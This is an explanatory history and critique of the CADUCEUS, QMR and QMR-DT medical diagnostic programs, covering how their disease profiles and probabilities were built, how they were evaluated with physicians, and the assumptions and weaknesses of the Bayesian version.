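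Its design brought back the causal network. Pople had come to think that a program needs detailed physiology to test whether a disease caused a finding, but that a program working through all the detail might never find the one disease that explains everything. He therefore proposed adding shortcuts to the network. For instance, one shortcut would connect jaundice directly to liver and bile duct disease in general, and another would connect pallor to the same general category. Where shortcuts from several findings met, the program would have a possible common explanation. It would examine the detailed chains underneath only after finding such a meeting point. Intermediate states would also deal with double counting, since abnormal handling of bilirubin could be a single item that accounted for both the blood test and the urine test.

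CADUCEUS was also meant to keep several interpretations of a case open at once and to drop one when the evidence no longer supported it. According to Pople, physicians who had tried INTERNIST-1 on real cases told him they needed to understand why the program interpreted a case as it did, and to know that it had considered their own interpretation. He planned to let them enter that interpretation and ask for a critique.

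The obstacle was the knowledge base, because published case reports rarely described how a disease develops over time or how severe each finding was, and the reports that did had no common format. Myers had already spent a person-decade on the profiles for INTERNIST-1, and Miller recalls him saying that he did not have another person-century of work left in his lifetime for the new ones. The project split in the mid-1980s. Pople and his colleagues continued with the new algorithms, while Myers and Miller kept the existing profiles and looked for a better way to use them.

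## Quick Medical Reference: the same knowledge in clinicians' hands

QMR grew out of the monthly chore of printing the knowledge base for Myers. After IBM's personal computer came out, Miller began copying the files from Stanford to his own machine and writing programs that let Myers sort the contents on screen. As the machines got faster, he added diagnostic procedures like INTERNIST-1's. Fred Masarie, a physician who had given up surgical training, wrote the first program for editing QMR's knowledge base and in 1985–86 became Miller's equal partner in the coding.

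### The end of the Greek Oracle

By this time Miller no longer believed in the kind of consultation INTERNIST-1 offered, in which a physician described the whole case, answered the program's questions and waited for the diagnoses. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), he and Masarie called this the "Greek Oracle" model. They argued that early developers had been too ambitious in adopting it, and that this helped explain why so few physicians accepted diagnostic programs.

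The main objection to INTERNIST-1 was that a consultation took an hour or more, while a physician who is stuck may only want to know, for example, which diseases resemble gout. As Miller puts it, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case. Hardly anyone could use the program anyway, because it ran on a shared computer at Stanford and an account required support from a federal grant.

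Miller also thought the oracle model was based on a mistaken view of diagnosis. A physician elicits a patient's story over time, decides which tests to order next, and sometimes tries a treatment to see whether the patient responds. A program that receives a finished list of findings is not involved in most of this work. He therefore treated the clinician as the most important component of the system and the program as an aid to the clinician's judgement. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign as a move to a much more interactive, user-controlled approach.

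### Textbook, spreadsheet and consultant

In its simplest use, QMR was an electronic textbook. A physician could ask for the most common findings of a disease, the diseases that predispose to a heart attack, or the parts of the history and examination that would best confirm suspected lupus. The program answered within seconds by sorting part of the knowledge base, so there was little to check in an answer beyond the entries themselves.

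Other functions worked more like a spreadsheet and combined entries from different profiles. One of them took a few findings and looked for a disease, or a set of related diseases, that fitted them. In Miller's example, the findings were fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count. QMR returned 135 ranked possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves, at the top. Lower possibilities included leukaemia, and rheumatoid arthritis together with two of its complications. Physicians would not read all 135 with equal care, so they depended heavily on the ranking.

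Another function screened for complications. If a physician entered diabetes, QMR followed the links from diabetes to other diseases and listed findings that would reveal damage to the retina, the kidneys or the coronary arteries. QMR also had a simulator that generated artificial patients for trainees to diagnose.

QMR could still analyse a full case and rank the diseases, as INTERNIST-1 had done, but a physician could now also propose a diagnosis and have the program critique it. The patient in the earlier scoring example was a chronic alcoholic with jaundice, Mallory bodies and a normal appetite. If the physician suggested alcoholic hepatitis, QMR would list the alcoholism, jaundice and Mallory bodies as findings the disease explains, and loss of appetite as expected but absent. It would also list findings to check for next, such as tenderness in the upper right of the abdomen, which most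 patients with the disease have.

This is much easier to check than a score of 9, because the physician can see which facts count for and against the diagnosis and can disagree about any of them. But the critique only covers a diagnosis the physician has already thought of, so physicians still needed the ranked list to find the overlooked diagnoses that had worried Myers.

### How a disease got its profile

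The functions all drew on the same disease profiles, which Miller estimated had taken about 50 person-years to build and maintain by 2010. A volunteer usually wrote the first draft of a profile, which took two to four weeks of full-time work. The volunteer was often a senior medical student or a resident, and sometimes a faculty member. The contributor read textbooks for an overview, then read 50 to 250 journal articles, and consulted specialists where the literature was inconsistent or thin. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had observed themselves. The average draft had 85 findings, with a range of 25 to 250, and linked the disease to eight or ten others.

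Contributors had to use the existing vocabulary of about 5,000 findings wherever they could. The words in each new term followed a fixed order, starting with the part of the body, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise".

Myers then led a seminar in which the clinicians compared the draft with the profiles of similar diseases to catch omissions. Miller gives the example of candidiasis, a fungal infection, that has spread through the body. If the profile of widespread tuberculosis includes urinary tract findings and the one for candidiasis doesn't, someone has to go back to the library to check whether physicians have reported such findings in candidiasis too.

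The frequencies came from published cases. From 1988, contributors used an editing program, QMR-KAT, that stored the articles behind each entry, a grade for how authoritative each article was, and counts such as 15 patients out of 31. It could average the counts to suggest a frequency. These records let a sceptic trace a frequency back to actual patients.

Evoking strengths, which still came mainly from clinicians' judgement, had no such trail. Once about half the knowledge base existed, Myers and his colleagues found it easier to "triangulate" a new value from the values they had already given to other diseases with the same finding. This makes the values consistent with each other, but they can still be wrong, because a new value set by comparison with inflated ones will probably be inflated too.

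As soon as a profile was ready, Myers tested it on an invented textbook case of the disease, and later on CPC cases and difficult local ones. When the program missed a well-documented diagnosis, he performed what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system" to see whether a gap in the knowledge base was responsible, and he filled the gap only if the literature supported the change. The project ran about 2,000 cases this way over its first two decades, and every two or three years it reran all the textbook cases to check that later edits had done no harm.

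Myers had decided early on never to tune the knowledge base to improve performance on particular cases. This was probably his most useful decision for anyone auditing the program. It means that a frequency of 4 is a claim about a disease that a specialist can dispute, rather than an adjustment made to get one difficult case right. Even so, the program's failures guided the reading. A missed diagnosis prompted a search for omissions, but a lucky correct diagnosis did not, so results on the stored cases would tend to overstate the program's accuracy.

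### Keeping the profiles current

Miller estimates that 1–3% of the known findings of a typical disease change each year, whereas the best treatment can change within a few years. He thinks the project lasted so long partly because findings change so slowly. At 1–3% a year, half of a disease's profile would change in 23 to 69 years.

Maintaining the whole knowledge base still took considerable work. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested a version of QMR that covered 623 diseases. At an average of 85 findings per disease, that is about 53,000 entries, of which some 500 to 1,600 would need to change every year.

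The project also aimed to review the literature on each disease again every five to ten years, or sooner if something important appeared. For example, the first profile of Legionnaires' disease relied on isolated case reports because the disease was new in 1976–77, and Myers redid it from scratch in 1980, after groups had begun to publish larger series. If every review took as long as a first draft, this schedule would have needed at least 2.5 and possibly as many as 10 person-years of work each year. The whole project averaged about 1.4, so either the later reviews were much quicker or many of them fell behind schedule.

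### Seven internists and one abscess

If profiles reflect the literature rather than the reader, physicians working separately should produce much the same profile. Giuse, Giuse and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction* with seven board-certified internists at different sites. All seven profiled acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, from the same 109 articles. Each chose the findings, estimated their predictive value and sensitivity (which evoking strength and frequency represent), and judged each article's relevance.

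All seven chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. Six of the seven agreed 9.8 times more often than chance, and five agreed 1.6 times more often. Miller calls the profiles remarkably similar and concludes that, with standard methods and enough clinical expertise, almost anyone could be expected to produce the same description of a disease.

That is more than the figures can support. Seven people are so unlikely to agree unanimously by chance that even a large multiple of that probability can be small. Suppose each internist had picked 30% of the candidate findings at random. All seven would then agree on about 0.02% of the candidates, and 78.6 times that is 1.7%. If each had picked 40%, the same multiple would give 13%. The multiples show only that the internists weren't choosing at random, not how much of one internist's profile would reappear in another's.

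Agreement also varied by finding. According to *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians*, the findings most likely to appear in every profile were those with the highest sensitivity (the ones most patients with the disease have). Rarer findings were therefore more likely to depend on who wrote the profile, and a rare finding can be the one that distinguishes a disease from similar ones. Because everyone started from the same articles, the experiment did not capture differences that would have come from separate literature searches. It is decent evidence that the method could reproduce the core of one profile, but it covers only one disease out of several hundred.

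### Entering the same patient twice

QMR's users were another source of variation because they had to describe each patient in the program's 5,000 terms and decide which facts to enter.

The profile of alcoholic hepatitis shows how much this could matter. Suppose two physicians know that a patient has a normal temperature and a good appetite and has not been vomiting. One enters fever, loss of appetite and vomiting as absent, while the other thinks this too ordinary to mention. Each of the three findings has a frequency of 4 in the disease, so under INTERNIST-1's scoring, alcoholic hepatitis would score 45 points lower for the first physician than for the second. That is half the lead INTERNIST-1 needed to conclude a diagnosis. QMR scored cases differently, but its results also depended on which findings its users chose to enter.

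In 1987, Richard Bankowitz, an internist in the Pittsburgh group, studied the problem with Blumenfeld and Miller by looking at how users abstracted and entered printed case histories. In 1991, he and two other colleagues compared the QMR terms that a physician and a physician's assistant selected. Miller's history cites both studies but doesn't give their results.

Some later evidence suggests that users shaped the program's output. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003), in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*, gave 70 internal medicine residents two to four hours of training in QMR and two months' online access to it. The residents then worked through four difficult cases on paper. For each, they listed possible diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, and revised the list. The researchers saved the last QMR screen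 for each case, which gave them 272 to analyse.

When used optimally, QMR put the right diagnosis among its top 20 suggestions in all four cases, but not all the residents got that result. Those who had already thought of the right diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, perhaps because they entered findings that pointed towards it, chose functions that would bring it up, or were better at describing patients. QMR was less likely to help the residents who had missed the diagnosis, who were the ones who needed it. An auditor who checked only the knowledge base and the scoring would not find this problem.

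### How good were the suggestions?

In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) compared QMR with three other commercial programs: Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, all based on actual patients. The researchers entered the cases using each developer's vocabulary, then compared the programs' ranked lists with the confirmed diagnoses and with the experts' lists.

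| Measure | Result across the four programs |
|---|---|
| Proportion of correct diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Average share of a program's suggestions that were relevant | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Experts' own diagnoses that a program also suggested | Less than half, on average |
| Relevant suggestions the experts had not thought of | About two per case |

No program did best on every measure. The last row is the best argument for using one, because two relevant diagnoses that a group of experts had overlooked could well be useful. But a physician had to pick them out of a list that was mostly irrelevant. In a list of 20 diagnoses, only about four to seven would be relevant. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were for physicians who could use the relevant information and ignore the rest. They didn't test whether physicians could do that, since no physician in the study used a program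 to diagnose a patient.

Bankowitz and others at Pittsburgh had already tried QMR in a working hospital, where they set up a prototype consultation service for difficult cases. They published a prospective evaluation in 1989. Miller lists the evaluation in his history but reports no figures from it. He argues strongly for such studies, saying that only use during actual care can show whether busy clinicians will tolerate the interface and whether the advice is worth their time.

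### Physicians before and after a consultation

The largest of these user studies tested QMR and Iliad in a laboratory. Friedman and colleagues recruited 216 people, with equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students, from three academic medical centres that had not helped to develop either program. After training, each participant worked on nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients, first alone and then with one of the programs, and wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses each time.

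Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. This modest gain is the net result of changes in both directions. One participant's data were lost, leaving 1,935 consultations. The following table is derived from the published counts.

| | Right diagnosis listed after | Not listed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
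| Not listed before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Friedman and colleagues report the 232 gains as 12.0% of all consultations and the 117 losses as 6.0%. But participants could lose the correct diagnosis only if they had already listed it, and gain it only if they hadn't. After the consultation, it was missing from 15% of the 764 lists that had included it and had been added to 20% of the 1,171 that hadn't. Participants were therefore only slightly more likely to add a correct diagnosis they had missed than to drop one they already had, and the overall gain was due in large part to how often their initial lists lacked it.

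The programs may not have caused all 117 losses. The study had no control group that reconsidered the cases without a program, and people may change a list anyway when they write it a second time, which would also account for some of the gains. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, which reports a later trial of a different kind of support, notes that participants in this study could name at most six diagnoses, so anyone with a full list had to remove one to add a program's suggestion. Berner and colleagues also pointed out in 2003 that nobody knew whether the programs had misled these users or the users had misunderstood accurate output.

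QMR improved the score for the quality of the whole list by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for Iliad. This is a little surprising, because Iliad printed an estimated probability beside each diagnosis, while QMR's knowledge base used only rough five-point scales. The result suggests that physicians could benefit from a program without probabilities, but it doesn't show that probabilities are unhelpful, because the programs differed in many other ways, including the diseases they covered. The published breakdown of gains and losses combines the two programs, so QMR's own rate of misleading people could be higher or lower than 6%.

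Students improved more than residents and faculty. When *Early diagnostic suggestions* excludes the students, accuracy among the 144 qualified physicians rises from 46.4% to 50.8%, which implies that the students' accuracy rose from roughly 26% to 35%. Suggestions from language models also seem to help less experienced people more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases before and after seeing a model's suggestions. Their scores improved, and the differences between levels were no longer significant, though with seven physicians at each level the study could have missed quite large differences.

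### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

Two studies of QMR alone show more clearly how physicians chose among its suggestions. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, had 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, use QMR on written cases. The researchers had grouped the cases by difficulty and by the likely quality of QMR's information, and the physicians did better on the easier cases and on those with better information. They were also more likely to choose the right diagnosis when QMR displayed it. The researchers concluded that QMR worked as a prompt and that physicians could use its helpful suggestions even when these appeared among irrelevant ones.

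This is encouraging, but physicians also have to notice when the list contains no right answer, which is harder than recognizing one that is there. Physicians performed better when QMR gave them better information, but that would happen whether they could reliably tell good information from bad or simply believed whatever they read. The study had no group working without QMR, so it can't show whether poor information made anyone perform worse than they would have alone.

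The 70 residents in the 2003 study were strongly anchored by the diagnoses they had made before opening QMR and tended to keep them. When they did change their answers, the changes were related to whether the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten on the screen. Anchoring makes physicians less likely to be misled by a bad list, but also less likely to correct a wrong diagnosis when the list is good.

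The effect of the top ten suggests that residents used a diagnosis's position on the list as a guide to its merit. That is reasonable with a list of 20 diagnoses, and more so with 135. If so, they were partly relying on the program for the sorting that Berner and colleagues had said in 1994 physicians would need to do themselves. None of these experiments randomly varied the right diagnosis's position, so they can't separate its influence from that of the case or the physician. But together with the 117 losses in Friedman's study, they give little reason to think that clinicians could reliably catch QMR's mistakes, even though they could inspect every entry behind a suggestion.

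### How QMR left the market

Before anyone planned to sell QMR, the Pittsburgh team gave free copies to physicians at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians, on condition that they signed up for a tutorial lasting three half-days. The team found that physicians expected functions the program didn't have and didn't know about many it had. An hour's lecture and demonstration didn't correct this, even with very capable clinicians. They had to sit down with an experienced user and type in their own problems.

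Research money was meanwhile becoming harder to justify, because funding agencies tend to see a mature program as a product that needs maintenance. Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that marketed QMR. A year or two later First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company along with the licence. The university kept ownership of the knowledge base and the programs. First Databank was still marketing QMR when Berner and colleagues tested it on their residents, but nobody was selling it by the time Miller published his history in 2010.

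Miller hypothesizes that sales faltered because First Databank's training didn't prepare physicians well enough to keep using the program. His experience at the tutorials supports this, but he offers no sales figures or surveys of former users. He was also one of QMR's authors and had received royalties from it, most of which he gave to charity. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006), a study of a rival program, explains the poor record of diagnostic aids in real clinics more simply, by the time it took to consult them. The rival let doctors type in free text and gave advice quickly. QMR had cut the wait for an answer to seconds or minutes, but its users still had to find the right terms among 5,000.

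## QMR-DT: turning the knowledge base into probabilities

While physicians were learning to use QMR, the group at Stanford was rebuilding QMR's knowledge base as a Bayesian network. Miller gave them the INTERNIST-1 files and collaborated on the project. They drew an arrow from each disease to every finding listed in its profile. The network has 534 diseases and 4,040 findings. On average, a disease points to about 76 findings, and a finding has about ten diseases pointing to it.

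Shwe and colleagues chose this knowledge base partly because earlier programs that used it had diagnosed well. INTERNIST-1 had performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians on the 1969 cases. Shwe and colleagues also cite the hospital evaluation by Bankowitz and others as showing that QMR did better than the ward team on patients who were difficult to diagnose. They expected a probability calculation on the same profiles to be accurate too.

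Shwe and colleagues wanted probabilities because they have an agreed meaning. A hospital could replace a disease's prior with its local figure, or start from an expert's estimate and correct it as cases came in. Nobody could do that with an evoking strength, which mixes how common a disease is with how it presents. They also planned to add values for the outcomes of tests and treatments, so that the program could recommend the ones worth their cost. The "decision theoretic" in QMR-DT's name refers to this plan, but the version they published only diagnoses.

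Henrion, who also worked on the project, described its two aims in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion, 1991). The first was to make the knowledge base more consistent and its independence assumptions explicit. The second was to give researchers a hard problem for testing new algorithms.

### Five probabilities for 40,740 links

For every arrow from a disease to a finding, noisy-OR needs the probability that a patient with only that disease has the finding. At a minute per arrow, an expert would need about 17 working weeks to supply them all. Henrion reports that Heckerman and Miller had already shown that these probabilities rise fairly reliably with INTERNIST-1's frequency numbers, so the group converted the frequencies instead. They asked Miller what range of probabilities each of the five frequencies covered and used the middle of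 each range.

The first two columns of the table give the result, and the other three compare it with INTERNIST-1's scoring. Under noisy-OR, an absent finding multiplies the odds of a disease by one minus the link probability, if the patient's other diseases stay the same. Ten times the natural logarithm of that factor gives its value in points.

| Frequency | Link probability | Factor if the finding is absent | As points | INTERNIST-1's points |
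|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −2.2 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −6.9 | −7 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −16 | −15 |
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.015 | −42 | −30 |

The agreement is surprisingly good, given that the older points were rules of thumb. For absent findings, at least, INTERNIST-1's scoring was close to a probability calculation.

The conversion is crude at the top of the scale. Suppose 95% of patients with a disease have some finding, and a contributor gave that finding a frequency of 5. The absence of the finding should multiply the odds of the disease by 0.05, but QMR-DT multiplies them by 0.015, so the resulting odds are less than a third of what they should be.

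An error in the conversion also affects every link with the same frequency. If 0.80 is too high for a frequency of 4, the errors on those links are all in the same direction, whereas contributors' errors in individual frequencies can be too high or too low and may partly cancel in a patient with many findings.

### Priors from hospital discharges

INTERNIST-1 had no prior probabilities, so Shwe and colleagues estimated them from data that the National Center for Health Statistics had compiled on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The center used diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and only about 60% of INTERNIST-1's diseases closely matched one. Where a disease covered several codes, the group added up the discharges. Where a code was broader than the disease, they treated its count as an upper limit. They then looked for priors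 that were far too high or too low and changed them using their own clinical experience.

Asthma, angina and diabetes have the highest priors, at 0.02. Ectopic ACTH syndrome, a rare hormonal disorder, has the lowest, a thousand times smaller. These are proportions of hospital patients, so they will be too low for diseases that doctors mostly treat outside hospital and too high for some that nearly always need admission.

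QMR-DT also adjusts each prior for the patient's age and sex:

P(disease | age, sex) = P(age | disease) × P(sex | disease) × P(disease) / (P(age) × P(sex))

The formula assumes that age and sex are independent, both among patients in general and among those with any one disease. Shwe and colleagues admit that these two assumptions are inconsistent with each other, but they used them as a first approximation because the statistics listed discharges separately by age and by sex.

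The statistics also left out some counts as negligible, and the group filled these gaps by subtraction. For primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the statistics listed 5,000 discharges in total and 4,000 for women, so the group entered 1,000 for men. If half of all patients were women, the formula would give women a prior 1.6 times the overall figure and men a prior 0.4 times that figure.

### The disease no man could have

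Subtraction gave the wrong prior for primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands produce too much of a hormone that controls salt. The statistics listed 3,000 discharges in total and 3,000 for women, but the men's figure was missing. Subtracting the women's figure from the total gave every man a prior of zero for the disease. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the evidence, so no test result could raise a man's probability above zero.

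Shwe and colleagues discovered this when the program gave the disease a probability of zero in a teaching case where it was the correct diagnosis. They replaced the men's count with 1,000, halfway between zero and the smallest count reported in the statistics, and ran the case again. The case was not one of the 23 in their main evaluation.

They had documented every step that led to the error, and anyone could have checked the subtraction, but nobody noticed until a case failed. A search for zero priors would have found the error, along with the correct zeros for diseases that men can't get. A smaller error would have been harder to catch, because a prior ten times too low for men would only have moved the disease further down the list.

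### Leaks from forty-four findings

Every finding in the network needs a leak probability, the chance that it occurs when no disease in the network causes it. Otherwise, a single finding that none of the patient's diseases could cause would make that combination of diseases impossible. INTERNIST-1 had no leak probabilities, so QMR-DT derived them from each finding's import, a rating of how much the finding needs explaining. A finding that hardly needs explaining presumably often occurs without any important disease.

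To turn this idea into a formula, let q be the probability that a modelled disease caused the finding in a patient who has it. Let c be the probability that a modelled disease causes the finding in a patient about whom nothing is known. A disease does this if the patient has it and it succeeds in causing the finding, so its contribution is its prior times its link probability. Since the diseases act independently,

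c = 1 − (1 − prior₁ × p₁) × (1 − prior₂ × p₂) × …

Everyone in whom a disease causes the finding has the finding, so q is c divided by the overall probability of the finding. That overall probability is therefore c/q. The patients whose finding has no modelled cause make up the difference between c/q and c, which gives

leak ≈ c × (1 − q) / q

This is approximate because the leak can also act in patients whose finding has a modelled cause, but the overlap is tiny for rare findings.

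The links and priors supply c, but q had to be derived from the import. Blackford Middleton, a physician in the group, reviewed 44 randomly chosen findings, about ten at each level of import. For each finding, he listed the most important diseases that could cause it, whether or not INTERNIST-1's developers had considered them significant enough to include. He then estimated the false-positive rate, followed by q. Shwe and colleagues fitted a straight line to his estimates, which gave q values of 0.39, 0.52, 0.65, 0.79 and 0.92 for imports of 1 to 5. Import explained 41% of the variation in his estimates.

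The two-disease network from earlier shows how much this matters. Its priors and links give a c of 0.0108.

| Import of the finding | q | Leak | Probability of A, given the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.017 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.0058 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.00094 | 0.85 |

The largest leak in the network is 0.153, for a fast heartbeat. The smallest is 0.000000058, for findings such as a blood culture growing the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a rare infection.

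The estimate of q for an import of 5 has a standard error of 0.106. Lowering q by one standard error makes the leak about 2.6 times as large, and raising it by the same amount puts q above 1, which is impossible. The leaks are therefore least certain, relative to their size, for the findings that most need explaining.

The leaks are probably also too low. INTERNIST-1's developers set the imports on the assumption that the knowledge base would eventually contain about 750 diseases, and the group made the same assumption when they calculated the leaks, but QMR-DT has only 534. When a patient has one of the missing diseases, the leaks are supposed to account for the findings. If they are too low, the network will tend to attribute the findings to a disease it does contain.

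Errors in the priors carry over into the leaks. Doubling the prior of every disease that causes a finding roughly doubles c, and therefore the leak, so the probability of each disease given that finding alone hardly changes. This protects the network against some mistakes in the priors, but an auditor who corrects a prior must also recompute the leaks.

### How many numbers did anyone judge?

The network has 45,314 probabilities, before any adjustment for age and sex.

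| Type | Number | Source | Probabilities judged directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 40,740 | Frequencies from 1 to 5 | Five ranges, by Miller |
| Priors | 534 | Hospital discharges in 1984 | Some corrections, by the group |
| Leaks | 4,040 | Imports from 1 to 5, with the links and priors | 44 estimates, by Middleton |

Apart from the corrected priors, two physicians supplied 49 probability judgments, and a computer calculated the rest. Contributors to the profiles had chosen each frequency individually, often from published cases, but on a five-step scale. A specialist who disputes a link of 0.80 can therefore separately question whether the frequency should be 4 and whether 4 should mean 0.80. The second question is much quicker to investigate and affects far more of the network.

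### The assumptions and their counterexamples

Shwe and colleagues list their assumptions and, unusually, give medical examples that violate nearly all of them. Two of these examples appeared earlier: the narrowed aortic valve that leads to heart failure, and the two diseases that weaken muscles by raising calcium.

Calcium also links findings to each other. An overactive parathyroid raises calcium, which can cause both constipation and muscle weakness. If a patient with the disease is constipated, the calcium is probably high, so weakness is more likely. QMR-DT has no intermediate state for calcium, so it treats constipation and weakness as independent once the disease is known.

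This assumption can make the network badly overconfident, as with the two bilirubin tests for alcoholic hepatitis that INTERNIST-1 double-counted. If each test has a link of 0.5 and a leak of 0.001, each positive result multiplies the odds of the disease versus no disease by about 500. If the two tests always agree, the second should not change the odds, but the network multiplies them by 500 again.

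Diseases in QMR-DT are either present or absent, with no degrees of severity. For example, if a patient with cirrhosis from years of heavy drinking has slow blood clotting, the cirrhosis is probably severe, and other signs of severe disease, such as a reduced supply of small arteries in the liver, become more likely. A network with separate states for mild and severe cirrhosis could represent this, but it would need two probabilities for each finding where QMR-DT has one.

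QMR-DT's oddest assumption is that diseases cause everything in their profiles, including the patient's history. The network has an arrow from heart attack to a history of smoking, which treats the smoking as an effect of the heart attack. Shwe and colleagues point out that in a patient whose only disease is a heart attack, learning of a history of diabetes should make smoking a little less likely, because the diabetes helps to account for the heart attack. But the network leaves the probability of smoking unchanged.

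The reversed arrow can also distort a diagnosis. If the profile of lung cancer lists smoking too, the cancer and the heart attack become alternative explanations for it. Confirming the cancer would then lower the probability of a heart attack, because the cancer already accounts for the smoking. In reality, smoking raises the risk of both. INTERNIST-1 had the same fault with alcoholism and alcoholic hepatitis. QMR-DT avoided the reversed arrow only for age and sex, which the group had built into the priors.

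The group also left the evoking strengths, the links between diseases and the relations between findings out of the network, though a preliminary procedure used the links between diseases to help choose which diseases to examine first. Leaving out the evoking strengths makes sense, since a network can calculate how strongly a finding suggests a disease. But the evoking strengths reflected decades of clinical judgement, and comparing them with the network's results could have been a useful check on both.

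### Twenty-three teaching cases

Shwe and colleagues tested the network on cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a continuing-education service for physicians. A specialist had written each case, and the service's editors had reviewed it. The group entered only findings that a doctor could have obtained early on, in an office, clinic or emergency room.

The researchers started with 62 cases. They dropped 15 because the diagnosis wasn't in QMR's knowledge base, six more because the main diagnosis wasn't in INTERNIST-1's, and three because the patient had several diseases. They used 15 of the remaining 38 while developing their algorithms and kept 23 for the test. A typical test case had 18 findings present and 20 absent.

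QMR had a slight advantage over QMR-DT because its vocabulary was newer and richer. A QMR user could record that a patient had no heart murmur by entering one term. QMR-DT used INTERNIST-1's vocabulary, which had more than 40 kinds of murmur but no general term, so the group marked one common kind as absent. QMR also had a disadvantage, because the group ran its scoring only once on each case and never used the interactive functions that its developers considered essential.

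Each program ranked the diseases, and the group recorded the rank of the correct one. The group also ran three altered versions of QMR-DT. One assumed that a patient has exactly one disease, another gave every disease a prior of 0.001, and the third gave every finding a leak of 0.00001.

| Program | First | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMR | 11 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
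| QMR-DT | 12 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| One disease only | 13 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Equal priors | 10 | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Equal leaks | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

QMR-DT ranked the correct disease higher than QMR in four cases, lower in six and the same in 12. In the remaining case, a patient with coeliac disease, QMR didn't list the diagnosis and QMR-DT ranked it 103rd, though both put malabsorption, the general problem that coeliac disease causes, at the top. The difference in ranks wasn't statistically significant, but the programs disagreed in so few cases that the test could easily have missed a real difference. The network was not obviously worse than QMR, but these results don't establish that it was just as good.

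The comparison also used only ranks, because QMR doesn't output probabilities. It therefore didn't test the probabilities that were supposed to make QMR-DT better. Nobody checked whether diseases that the network gave a probability of 0.9 were present nine times out of ten.

### A patient on the pill

QMR-DT's worst result compared with QMR was a case of papillary carcinoma, a thyroid cancer, which QMR ranked second and QMR-DT ranked 57th. In *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, their first report of the test, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues traced the failure to one blood result. The patient had a high level of the thyroid hormone T3, a finding that isn't in the profile of papillary carcinoma. QMR-DT therefore ranked subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation that raises T3, higher.

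The case writer had intended the T3 as a distraction. The patient was taking oral contraceptives, which can raise T3, but the network has no arrows between findings and couldn't connect the two. QMR's knowledge base also lacked this connection. But QMR took a limited number of points off the cancer's score for failing to explain the T3, and the other evidence for a malignant thyroid outweighed that penalty.

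In a network with very small leaks, an unexplained finding can count much more heavily against a disease. If a finding has the median leak of 0.00019 and a rival disease causes it half the time, the finding favours the rival by about 2,600 to one over a disease that doesn't list it, unless a third disease can account for it. A finding missing from a disease's profile, which lowered the disease's score by a few dozen points in INTERNIST-1, can therefore determine the diagnosis.

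### Why the leaks mattered more than the priors

Replacing 534 priors with a single number made little difference, although the original priors covered a thousandfold range. Shwe and colleagues suggest that their priors may have been inaccurate, that the teaching cases may not have reflected how common each disease is in hospitals, or that the findings were strong enough to outweigh the priors.

The second explanation deserves more weight than the group gives it. Editors choose teaching cases to cover a range of diseases, so a rare disease is much more likely to appear in a set of 23 than in 23 consecutive patients. Priors that correctly favour common diseases would help with real patients but could hurt performance on these cases. The group also recalculated the leaks to match the priors, so the test didn't vary the priors alone. The result is weak evidence that a clinic could do without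 accurate priors.

Equal leaks made the network significantly worse. In one case, giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that often affects the head, fell from first to 352nd in the ranking, and in another, spasm of the gullet fell from fourth to 445th.

*Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (1996) gives the formula that helps explain this. The smaller the leak, the more a present finding can raise the odds of a disease. With a link of 0.5, the finding multiplies the disease's odds by about 280 if the leak is 0.0018, the QMR-DT average, and by 50,000 if the leak is 0.00001. Most patients have a few findings that their disease doesn't explain. With such a tiny leak, the network gives a higher probability to another disease than to chance as the cause of these findings, and the added diseases may also be credited with findings that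 the correct disease caused.

However, the test not only made all the leaks equal but also made them 19 times smaller than the median and 180 times smaller than the mean. The group acknowledge that another value might have given different ranks. The results show that leaks of 0.00001 are much too small for many findings, but not whether each finding needs its own leak or one sensible value would do.

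The leak probabilities had the largest measured effect of any set of numbers the group varied, and they rested on one physician's estimates for 44 findings. A careful reviewer would probably have checked the network's 40,740 links before the leaks.

### Patients with several diseases

The version of QMR-DT that allowed only one disease did slightly better than the full network, and took seconds while the full network took more than an hour. This is unsurprising, because every test patient had only one disease. The cases therefore didn't test the full network's ability to handle combinations of diseases, which was the main reason for its complexity.

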